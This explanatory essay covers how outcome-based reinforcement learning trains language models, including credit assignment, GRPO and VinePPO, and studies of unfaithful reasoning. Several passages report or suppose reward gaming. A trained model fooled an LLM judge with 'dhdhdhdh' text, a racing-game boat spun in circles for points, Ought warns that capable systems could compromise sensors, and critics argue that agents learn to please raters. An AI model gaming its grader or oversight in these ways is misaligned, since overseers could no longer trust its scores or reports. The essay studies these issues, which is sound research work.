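Byrnes asked whether MuZero counts as reinforcement learning, because porby had put "RL" in quotation marks when discussing successes that relied on world models. MuZero, a DeepMind system, plans with a model it learns for itself, and it reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules. porby replied that it does count, but that the label is too broad to be useful for predicting how a system will behave. porby cared more about how far the optimiser can depart from what its designers intended. MuZero can discover superhuman play, but the structure of the game guides it, so porby saw no need to fear that it would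 become a general superintelligence with strange goals.

Byrnes replied that this reassurance would not apply to an agent that could learn about anything in the world, including itself. He also wanted porby to limit the claim about sparse reward to known techniques. Future algorithms might build world models automatically, or work out useful intermediate rewards for any goal, and then find surprising solutions to hard problems without close guidance.

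porby answered that these future techniques would themselves be guidance. In porby's picture, training methods lie on a spectrum from the hypercomputer that tries everything to a model that learns to predict examples, with MuZero nearer to the prediction end. The less guidance a method has, the harder it is to foresee what it will find, and the less likely it is to find anything at all. An agent guided by a strong language model might become superhuman in open-ended domains, but people could make much better guesses about where its training would lead.

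Byrnes accepted this for both ends of the spectrum but rejected it for the middle. He argued that a system can have enough structure to learn well and still find solutions its programmers never imagined. For example, someone who reads MuZero's source code can predict that it will probably play winning strategies, but not which ones. He also argued that nobody could study the brain's architecture and learning signals and work out that people would one day invent nuclear weapons.

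porby didn't disagree, and replied that knowing which strategies an agent will find is different from knowing the scope of its optimisation. MuZero's strategies are unforeseeable, but people can still be confident that the original system is not pretending to play chess while pursuing some other aim. For porby, safe use requires understanding the scope. porby also granted that improved versions of MuZero in more general environments could do surprising things, and that this makes them more concerning.

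So both accept that a distant reward needs some guidance and that a guided learner can still find things nobody foresaw. Their position is less opposed to outcome reward than porby's opening example suggests. The guidance can be a learned world model, and no person has to know the right steps. Silver and colleagues could agree with nearly all of this, since they also expect a good agent to turn its reward into richer signals.

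The word "guidance" has become too broad. If an agent someday learns a great deal from a distant reward, porby could credit guidance from its world model or from regularities in its environment, and still maintain the claim. A fair test would require specifying in advance which kinds of help the agent must do without, such as human data or a perfect simulator.

### One number for a long attempt

Karpathy's main complaint in the Patel interview is that outcome reward gives a poor training signal. If a model tries a maths problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three more likely, including any wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work yields one number, which the algorithm spreads over the whole attempt. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide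 which parts had helped.

A right-or-wrong grade carries one bit of information when both results are equally likely, and less otherwise. For the hardest of the three Codex problems described earlier, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.005, a grade carries about 0.045 bits on average. The model would need about 22 attempts, regardless of their length, to receive one bit.

This complaint is about inefficiency more than about what is possible. A wrong turn that lowers the chance of success should appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so some of the noise will average out. Karpathy himself says that reinforcement learning beats imitation and can discover solutions a human might never find. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes a more hopeful case, in which algorithms learn to assign credit to individual tokens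 across attempts millions of tokens long. This is a forecast, and the article acknowledges that extremely sparse credit assignment is a bottleneck now.

Patel asked why developers don't reward the steps of a solution. Karpathy answered that checking a final answer takes a simple comparison, whereas nobody has an obvious automatic way to give partial credit. Many laboratories ask a language model to judge partial solutions, but the model being trained tends to learn to produce bad solutions that the judge scores highly. In one case he remembered, a model's reward suddenly jumped until it seemed to have solved mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was unlike anything in the judge's training and which the judge rated as perfect. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will still score other bad solutions highly. He guessed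 that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He expects the eventual fix to involve models that review their own work, but says he hasn't seen anyone show convincingly that this works at scale.

### How much a final grade costs in theory

Mathematical work on feedback at the end of an attempt only partly supports Karpathy. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives only a good-or-bad label for each complete attempt. If the labels follow a rule of known mathematical form with unknown parameters, the paper's algorithm learns efficiently, and its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate.

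Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, allow much more general rewards. Leaving out some smaller factors, their algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to at most

C × H³ / ε²,

where H is the number of steps in an attempt and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. C, the *coverability*, is small when one fixed mixture of situations and actions gives decent weight to everything that any of the candidate policies would encounter. Doubling the length of an attempt multiplies this bound by eight if C stays the same, which is expensive but not hopeless. The algorithm infers a reward for each step, chosen so that the step rewards add up to the observed results, while also learning to predict future reward. So it makes its own dense signal out of outcomes. It has to learn both together, because a learner that settles on step rewards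 first can get stuck in situations that teach it nothing new.

They also construct a two-step problem in which outcome reward makes learning far harder, even though the learner already knows how its actions change the situation. The reward depends on d unknown quantities. With a reward after each step, known algorithms need roughly d²/ε² attempts, but with only the total at the end, any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Doubling d therefore multiplies the number of attempts by about four with step rewards, and roughly squares it with outcome reward.

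These results show that outcome reward is neither always hopeless nor always nearly as good as step rewards. They don't show which kind of problem mathematics or programming resembles. They also depend on the algorithm having a good approximation to the truth among the functions it can choose from, which is a form of prior knowledge. For a model that could write any text, C would presumably be enormous. Pretraining may help by narrowing the candidates to policies that write sensible text.

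### Different signals for different parts

Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argued for using several learning signals three years before his exchange with porby. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues for several reward numbers because an agent has several objectives. Byrnes instead wants different parts of an agent to learn from different signals, even when the agent as a whole has one purpose.

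Byrnes's first case is a young songbird that must learn its song while dividing its time between practice and looking for food. The worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. A single reward for good singing would make practice least rewarding for the birds that need it most. Rewarding improvement fails too, because a bad singer who improves slowly would give up. The solution is to send two signals, so that the part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, and the part that allocates time gets more reward for practice when the singing is bad. Byrnes cites neuroscience research suggesting that evolution arrived at this solution.

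A true outcome reward, given once at the end of the season for the finished song, would also make practice worthwhile, but the bird could hardly learn from one reward a season. The two signals make up for an outcome that arrives too late.

Byrnes concludes from a second case that the parts of an agent that form beliefs should learn to predict accurately, and should not learn from the reward that shapes its choices. In this case, a man named Ned goes camping, hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If his whole brain changed to make such bad experiences less likely, he would be less keen to camp there again, which is sensible. But he would also be less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider when he sees one.

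AlphaZero follows this advice to some extent, since its forecast of who will win isn't rewarded for being optimistic. The forecast is still trained to match the result of the game, so separate training signals don't necessarily require separate human judgements. Ned's story is a reason not to train everything with reward, but it doesn't settle whether people need to score anything besides the outcome.

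Byrnes found the 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues confusing because it doesn't clearly distinguish learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as reward maximisation, reward was obviously enough, since humans exist. If the claim is about learning within a lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false of animals, whose brains also use inborn circuits and learn by prediction. He anticipates the reply that an agent with all these parts is still a reinforcement learner. He would accept that, but it isn't how he understood the paper, so this part of the dispute seems to be largely about wording.

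In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response to Silver and Sutton's later essay, Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience but disputes their plan for controlling it. He also describes how people get reinforcement learning to work today. They train an agent, see what it does, change the reward or the environment if they don't like it, and try again. For example, a boat in a racing game earned points by spinning in circles, and a designer could respond by adding waypoints to the reward. This help is easy to overlook because a simple final reward may have been chosen only after several others failed.

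### Supervising the process

The research organisation Ought focuses on tasks that provide no outcome to reward. Its essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) contrasts predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead with predicting them 30 years ahead. Developers can collect millions of results for the short task but almost none for the long one. Ought argues that if developers train only on outcomes, AI will get better at holding people's attention and persuading them in short conversations before it gets better at long-range forecasting or policy.

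A process-based system, in Ought's terms, divides a task into parts that people can understand, and people supervise its reasoning directly. Such a system might investigate whether iron supplements would help someone by clarifying the question, searching for studies, checking whether each was a randomised trial, discarding the weak ones and summarising the rest. People can demonstrate or check each part without waiting to see whether the supplements worked. Engineers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules, rather than because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

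The telescope is a weaker example than it looks, because its engineers presumably knew which modules to trust partly from whether earlier ones had passed or failed tests. If so, they had learned what a good process was from outcomes on smaller tasks. This suggests a mixture of process and outcome supervision, and Ought expects most systems to end up somewhere between the two.

Ought also worries that capable systems will game outcome measures, for instance by compromising the sensors that supply the score. Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" story shows that scores for individual steps can be gamed too. Ought places more hope in people understanding what each part of a system does than in grading the parts.

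Ought acknowledges in its essay that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained only on final results replaced more structured ones, and that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system for it. Its argument is therefore about tasks without outcomes to train on, and it does not claim that outcome reward produces less ability where outcomes exist. The argument would be much weaker if ability gained on short, gradable tasks carried over to long ones.

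### What each position predicts

The table states the positions a little more boldly than their defenders always do, so that evidence can count against them.

| Position | Finding useful behaviour | Keeping it | Generalising it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is enough | A good learner in a rich environment keeps finding new abilities | Anything that raises the final reward becomes more common, whether or not anyone foresaw it | A varied environment makes general abilities worth learning | Learners in rich environments stop improving despite more experience, until someone adds human data or step rewards |
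| Prior knowledge does the work | Training finds only what the policy already produces now and then | Reward makes those behaviours reliable | Ability carries over about as far as the pretrained knowledge does | A learner without human data gains broad ability, or training produces solutions that the base model would not reach in any realistic number of attempts |
| Learning needs denser signals | Progress slows sharply as attempts get longer | Wrong turns survive alongside useful steps | Ability stays weak on tasks that have no measurable outcome | On long tasks, outcome reward matches step rewards for the same number of attempts, and the reasoning is just as sound |

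## How credit assignment keeps a useful step that nobody foresaw

Suppose one attempt at the square-root equation happens to include a useful step, such as going back to check the four candidates. If the step makes a right answer more likely, the mathematics of training implies that rewarding the final answer will, on average, make the step more common, even if nobody thought of it in advance. In any single round of training, luck can outweigh this effect.

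### The policy gradient

DeepSeek's training algorithm and most related algorithms estimate the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change a policy to raise its average reward. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, derives it in a few steps.

Let θ be one of the policy's adjustable numbers. Let P be the probability that the policy produces a particular attempt, and R the reward for that attempt. The average reward is

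J = Σ P × R,

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the reward for any given attempt, because the grader isn't part of the policy. So the slope of J (how fast it rises as θ increases) is the sum of R times the slope of P.

That sum has far too many terms to compute, but a rule from calculus helps. The slope of log P equals the slope of P divided by P. Substituting this gives

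slope of J = Σ P × R × (slope of log P).

Each term now has the weight P, so the sum is an average over the policy's own attempts, and we can estimate it from a sample of them.

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so log P is a sum with one term per action. A random environment, such as a game with dice, adds terms of its own, but these don't depend on θ, so their slope is zero. Changing the policy also changes which situations it gets into, but this needs no separate correction, as Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* explain. The training program therefore needs no formula for how the environment works.

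The last step is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others by the same total. Over the policy's own choices, the slope of the log-probability therefore averages out to zero, and subtracting the same b from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. The result is

slope of J = average of (R − b) × (sum of the slopes of the actions' log-probabilities).

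When b is the average reward, the rule raises the log-probability of every action in an attempt that beat the average and lowers it for an attempt that fell short, in proportion to the difference.

The grader supplies only R in this formula, and the training program computes everything else from the policy. Any procedure that assigns a number to a finished attempt can therefore serve as the grader. It doesn't have to detect a check, or even process the part of the solution that contains one.

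In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) proved an early version of this result for networks of units that act partly at random. Every unit receives the same reward and adjusts its own connections using only that reward and its own input and output, without any information about which other units helped. If all the units learn at the same rate, the network still moves, on average, exactly along the gradient of expected reward. Williams also extended the method to tasks in which one reward arrives at the end of an episode, as in RLVR.

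### Eight attempts at one equation

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same question. The *advantage* of an attempt is

A = (R − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the square-root equation. Three of them check the candidates, although nobody planned for this. Two of those three reach the right answer, and so does one of the other five. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. A success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and a failure has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

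| Kind of attempt | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, right answer | 2 | +1.29 | +2.58 |
| Checks, wrong answer | 1 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Doesn't check, right answer | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Doesn't check, wrong answer | 4 | −0.77 | −3.10 |

Checking gains +1.81 in total and not checking loses the same amount, so the update makes the model more likely to check. Two of the attempts still assign credit wrongly. One included a sound check but then made an arithmetic mistake, so it lowers the probability of both the check and the mistake. Another skipped the check and succeeded by luck, so it raises the probability of skipping. The total favors checking only because attempts that included a check succeeded more often.

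GRPO differs slightly from the derivation because it includes each attempt in that attempt's own baseline and divides by the standard deviation. With a right-or-wrong reward, these differences change the size of the average update for a question but not its direction.

### When training keeps a step

The effect on a step has an exact form when the policy faces a single choice between taking it and not taking it. Let p be the probability of taking it, q1 the success rate with it and q0 the success rate without it. The average reward is then

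J = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0,

which rises by q1 − q0 for each unit of p. Networks usually adjust the *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), because this can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. When the log-odds rise, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). So the gradient on the log-odds of the step is

p(1 − p)(q1 − q0).

In the example, p is 3/8, q1 is 2/3 and q0 is 1/5, which gives 0.109. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives 0.226, which is the +1.81 from the table divided by the eight attempts.

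The sign depends only on q1 − q0, so training favours a step when it raises the score, whether or not anyone intended it. The formula has no term for elegance or a mathematician's approval. Training reinforces the short solution that avoids the fourth-degree equation as much as any other route that reaches the right answer equally often. It also reinforces a step that exploits a fault in the grader, if that step raises the score.

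Both success rates also depend on what the policy does afterwards. If the model checks the four candidates, finds that three are false and answers 0 anyway, q1 equals q0 and outcome reward doesn't reinforce the check. It starts to do so once the model has learned to act on the result. This dependence is also why outcome reward could reinforce wrong choices in the two-step problem of the previous section. A "useful" step here is one that helps the current policy, which isn't always one that would help an expert.

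The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/2 and very small for rare steps. With the same success rates, a check that appears in 1% of attempts gets a push about 24 times weaker than one that appears in 3/8 of them, so rare steps are slow to become common.

### Why luck averages out, and how slowly

Training can treat every action in a successful attempt as a good one because the policy chooses its actions at random. At a given point in a solution, with the same text behind it, chance alone determines whether the model checks its work, so the attempts that check and those that don't form something like the two arms of a randomised trial. With ordinary observational data, crediting every action this way would be a crude mistake. If a student checks her work only on easy problems, for example, her checked answers will be right more often whether or not the checking helps.

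Sound early algebra might still make both checking and success more likely, so checks would appear mostly in successful attempts. The formula corrects for this by giving more probable choices smaller updates. If the model checks 90% of the time after sound algebra, each check moves the log-odds of checking by 0.1 times the advantage, while each omission moves them by 0.9 times the advantage in the other direction. Checks are nine times as common as omissions, so if checking doesn't affect success, the updates cancel on average.

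However, it can take many groups to distinguish a useful step from a useless one. Suppose three attempts check and five don't, as in the group above, but checking is useless and every attempt succeeds with probability 0.375. The check still gets a positive total in about 47% of such groups and a negative one in about 51%, so a single group is almost no evidence of whether checking helps. Even if the true success rates are 2/3 with checking and 1/5 without, as in the example, the check gets a negative total in about 9% of groups. Over 100 groups, a useful step's gains add up roughly a hundredfold while the noise grows only about tenfold, so the useful step eventually stands out.

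This was a single choice with a very large effect. A real solution contains thousands of tokens, and all of them receive the same advantage even though most choices matter much less. Karpathy's complaint about "sucking supervision through a straw" refers to the resulting noise.

### Scoring an attempt from the middle

One way to reduce the noise is to estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. The *value* of a point in an attempt, V, is the average final reward the current policy would earn by continuing from there. When reward comes only at the end, the advantage of a step is the value just after it minus the value just before it.

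In the example, V is 0.375 before the model decides whether to check. It rises to 0.667 after a check and falls to 0.2 if the model moves on without one. The attempt that checked and then slipped now receives +0.29 for the check and −0.67 for the slip that followed. These add up to −0.375, which is its reward of 0 minus the mean reward of 0.375, so the total penalty is unchanged but now applies to the slip instead of the check.

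Nobody knows the true values, so developers usually train a second network, the *value network*, to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. AlphaZero's forecast of the winner is a prediction of this kind. OpenAI recommends using the predicted value as a baseline because it makes learning faster and more stable.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well value networks predict the final reward in mathematics. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that relies on a value network, and estimated the true value at each step by letting the model finish the solution 256 times. By the usual statistical measure, the value networks were well trained. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps, the larger model's value network picked the one with the highest true value at close to chance level for most of training.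 Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the network can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but not for later steps, which vary too much.

Their alternative, VinePPO, doesn't use a value network. A language model can resume from any partial text, so the training program stops at each step of an attempt, has the model finish the solution nine more times, and uses the share of right answers as the value. It uses these continuations only to estimate values, not to update the policy directly. The share is an unbiased but noisy estimate. In the example, nine continuations from before the check and nine from after it would estimate the check's advantage at 0.29, give or take about 0.22.

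Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the methods on grade-school and competition problems, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters that had first learned from worked solutions. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy on both kinds of problem with both models. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner, in about a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one. The two methods differed only in how they estimated advantages, so better credit assignment is the likely cause of the improvement. At the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO also scored higher than the other methods on new problems.

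Most steps made little or no difference to the measured chance of success. Giving every step the same advantage therefore mostly credits or blames text that neither helped nor hurt, which adds noise to every update.

Branching from the middle of an attempt gives each step a separate score, much as a process reward does, but the score reflects only how often the policy succeeds from there. A false step that tends to lead to the right answer would score well. The method also requires returning to an earlier state. A program can restore a half-written proof exactly, but an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database can't easily undo the action. The 2026 survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes credit assignment for language models as the shared bottleneck of training for reasoning and training for action, and as harder for agents.

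### Whether the agent has to want the reward

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained reinforcement learning agent, meaning that the agent usually isn't trying to maximise it. People often describe agents as if they were, which can make it puzzling that reward preserves a step nobody asked for. In policy gradient methods, Turner's main subject, reward is a number that the training program uses to compute an update, and a model that solves the square-root equation never has to represent that number. Turner thinks of reward as a tool that carves habits of thought into a network, rather than a statement of what the network will value.

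His example is an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Pressing the button strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the agent may learn that the button causes the updates. But if thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes, training has not strengthened them, and the agent has no particular reason to seize the button. He argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly want other things.

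Some researchers who replied to him accept this account of the mechanism but doubt that the conclusion follows for capable systems. An agent that understands its situation could choose whatever it expects to earn reward, and this policy will earn more than focusing on the task whenever the two call for different actions. If human raters approve of 80% of correct answers, but 85% when the answers are worded to please them, training favours the pleasing wording. These critics also think the comparison with people is weak, because human brains may contain much besides reinforcement learning.

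Seeking reward can count as a step in the two-way formula, which helps to locate the disagreement. Turner's argument is strongest when p is close to zero, because the agent hardly ever considers its reward, or when q1 equals q0, because doing the task and earning the reward always coincide. The critics expect sophisticated agents to consider their reward, and they expect graders to leave a gap between doing the task and earning the reward. Turner has since conceded part of the first point, saying in a later note that he had not understood that pretraining on text could make thoughts about reward available from early in reinforcement learning. A program that checks mathematical answers probably leaves a much smaller gap than a human rater does.

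Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and an unforeseen step depends on this effect to survive. The critics don't deny the effect. Much of the dispute is about what goals an agent ends up with.

### From useful steps to sound reasoning

A step that raises the score need not be logically sound. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the two usually go together. Let p be the share of attempts whose reasoning is correct throughout, α the success rate of those attempts, and β the success rate of the rest. They show that in large groups, the average advantage of correct reasoning approaches

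(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from the scaling, this is the two-way formula with a whole line of reasoning in place of one step. Correct reasoning gains whenever α is greater than β, and they expect pretraining to ensure that it is.

Wen and colleagues take this to mean that RLVR differs in kind from ordinary reinforcement learning because it reinforces rigorous logic. That goes further than the proof, which works equally well with any other property in place of correctness. They themselves substitute length for correctness to explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer. They also acknowledge that α may sometimes be lower than β, in which case training reinforces flawed reasoning.

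They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with outcome reward and had a smaller model judge the reasoning behind its correct answers. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps of training, but slowly. After 180 steps, nearly all final answers to the easier training questions were right, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of responses. This is unsurprising given the formula, because once flawed reasoning reaches the right answer almost as often as sound reasoning does, the difference between α and β is close to zero and little pressure remains to remove the flaws.

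### Written steps that do no work

Written reasoning can also have no effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) introduced two measures to detect this.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The test cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. It compares the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and averages the results. If the answer was as likely after the first token as at the end, the score is close to 0.

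*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. The score is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. They describe the measure as permissive because reasoning that leaves out necessary steps can still pass.

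The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and exercises that includes rotating matrices, small sudokus and geometry. In the main results, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one kind of number puzzle, the Llama model's reasoning ended up as the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

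A low CIR score alone is ambiguous, because a model could do all the necessary reasoning in its first few words and fill the rest with irrelevant text. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the model again on the same tasks without letting it write any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned finished about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the version that answered directly. Where either measure was high, it finished 18 points more accurate. In the first group, the network had apparently learned to produce the answer without using the written reasoning.

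This fits the policy gradient. In a successful attempt, idle text receives the same positive advantage as everything else, so in any single batch it can be reinforced without contributing to the success. Over many batches, the gains and losses cancel because q1 equals q0. Training then has no systematic tendency to keep or remove the text, which can drift into vagueness or shrink to a placeholder. A written step that survives training may therefore be useful or merely harmless. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) makes the related point that RLVR rarely rewards the reasoning directly, which may lead to poor reasoning strategies.

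The models were small and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and many of the tasks could evidently be solved without any. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, where answering without reasoning is presumably less reliable, outcome reward raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Even there, neither measure tests whether the reasoning is true. Yu and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a solution for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The model describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gets 4.5. The region is actually a square standing on one corner, but its area is also 4.5. The grader would have given this solution full marks, and a reader who followed its steps would have reached the same number.

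One of the two remedies they tried adds either measure to the outcome reward, so the model gets a higher reward for reasoning that affects its answer or that a reader can follow. Both measures generally rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. On tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, the additional reward didn't reliably help it find more.

The other remedy is to show the model examples first. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and collected worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, and then used outcome reward as before. Without examples, causal importance fell to about 0.05 and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance rose to about 0.4 during outcome-reward training, and sufficiency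 reached about 0.65. Runs with more examples generally finished at 50% to 63% accuracy. On these tasks, outcome reward could therefore keep and strengthen this kind of reasoning once the model was producing it, but had not led the model to produce it without examples.

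## Can trial and error find a first success?

Outcome reward can strengthen a useful step only after the model has taken that step in an attempt that succeeded. Unless the model learns the step from worked examples, its first success has to come by chance. That may take a few attempts or more than any computer could run, depending on the task and on what the model already does.

### When every attempt fails

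GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of its group. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is 0 and the group does not change the policy. The same happens when all 16 succeed, so the model learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures.

A different baseline wouldn't help, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, and here that average is zero. If the algorithm subtracted 0.5, for example, each failed attempt would make its own actions less likely, but these updates would cancel out on average and the policy would only drift randomly.

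In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes such a run. The task was far beyond the base model, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma also warns that a flat reward is normal at the start of a run, which makes it hard to recognise a run that will never learn. After N failures and no successes, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/N. So even after 10,000 failures, the success rate could be 0.0003. At that rate, about one in 200 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and training could begin.

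### A 20-step lock

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after 20 correct presses in a row, with no sign of progress on the way. A learner that presses at random opens it with probability 1/2^20, or about once in 1.05 million attempts. If it makes its attempts in groups of 16, about one group in 65,500 will contain a success.

If the learner has a prior that picks the right button 90% of the time, it opens the lock with probability 0.9^20, or about once in 8 attempts, and 87% of its groups contain at least one success. Even a prior that is right 60% of the time reduces the average wait from a million attempts to about 27,000. Pretraining on text can supply such a prior, which is probably the main reason outcome reward works on language models at all.

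A curriculum can do even better. The learner starts with 19 correct presses already entered, so it has to find only the last one, which takes about two tries. Once it has learned that press, it starts with 18 entered, and so on. Learning the whole lock this way takes about 40 tries.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) analysed nearly the same puzzle, a walk along a cliff on which one wrong action ends the attempt. When every attempt began at the start of the walk, the training needed grew exponentially with the walk's length. When the starting point moved back gradually from the end, the training needed grew with the square of the length. However, setting the lock one step from opening requires knowing the first 19 presses. Salimans and Chen took their starting points from a recorded solution.

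### The long wait before a rare step takes off

Even after the first success, a rare step takes a long time to become common. The previous section gave the gradient on the log-odds of a step as p(1 − p)(q1 − q0), where p is the probability of taking the step and q1 and q0 are the success rates with and without it. Converting from log-odds to p adds another factor of p(1 − p), so with a learning rate of 1, p grows at the rate

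dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(q1 − q0).

Solving this for the time T that the step needs to reach a probability of 50% gives

T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 log((1 − p)/p)] / (q1 − q0),

where p is now the starting probability. When p is small, the term 1/p is much larger than the others, so a step that is ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50%, with q1 − q0 = 0.4 |
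|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 270 |
| 0.001 | 2,530 |

The units depend on the learning rate, so only the ratios matter. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes a lone success in a group of 16 count about four times as much. This shortens the time when success is rare, but it still grows as 1/p once most groups contain no success.

A step whose probability starts at 0.001 takes about 2,530 units to reach 0.5. About 2,260 of those are needed to reach 0.01, and only the last 33 to go from 0.1 to 0.5. On a training chart, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes such curves for two model families, on tasks that include writing code to simulate bouncing balls, and presents them as evidence that reinforcement learning discovers new strategies. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for that, because the formula produces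 the same shape for a step that the policy could already take once in a thousand attempts.

### Learning to follow a chain

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can learn a procedure with many steps when reward comes only at the end, using a task simple enough to allow proofs. The model receives a list of links that form two separate chains of n points each, and a starting point on one of the chains. It has to name the last point of that chain. It may name other points first, and the attempt ends when it names either end point. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the other.

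The first result is a proof that the task needs intermediate steps. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token, which limits how much sequential work it can do before answering. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably answer immediately for chains of every length. If it can write points down first, each point gives it another pass, and a single layer is enough.

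Several procedures earn nearly full reward. The obvious one is to follow the links forward, but a model could also wander back and forth along the correct chain for thousands of steps before reaching the right end, and it would earn the same reward.

The main positive theorem is that outcome reward leads to the direct route if enough of the training examples are easy, meaning that they start close to the end of a chain. Suppose a share c of the examples start within some fixed distance of the end. Then a training time proportional to at most

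n² / (c × ε²)

is enough for the model to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point. This holds for any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. Doubling the length of the chain multiplies the bound by four, and halving the share of easy examples doubles it. (A 1% chance of error per step would still spoil 63% of journeys of 100 steps, so long chains need a smaller ε and more training than the n² suggests.)

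The negative theorem covers training without easy examples. If every example starts more than some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

The proof depends on the model being equally likely to finish at either end after it jumps to an unrelated point. In a simplified version, the model steps forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise jumps. From three steps away, a forward first step leads to success 82% of the time and a jump 50% of the time, so q1 − q0 is 0.32. From 30 steps away, a forward first step leads to success only 50.08% of the time, and q1 − q0 is about 0.0008, because a later jump will almost certainly undo the first step's progress. About half of these long attempts still earn the reward, but those successes carry almost no information about which steps were good.

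#### The same effect in language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion parameters each, on systems of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1. To find the requested variable, the model has to work through other equations first. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. The hardest problems require a chain of 14 equations, and all the scores below are for these problems.

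| Length of chain in training | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

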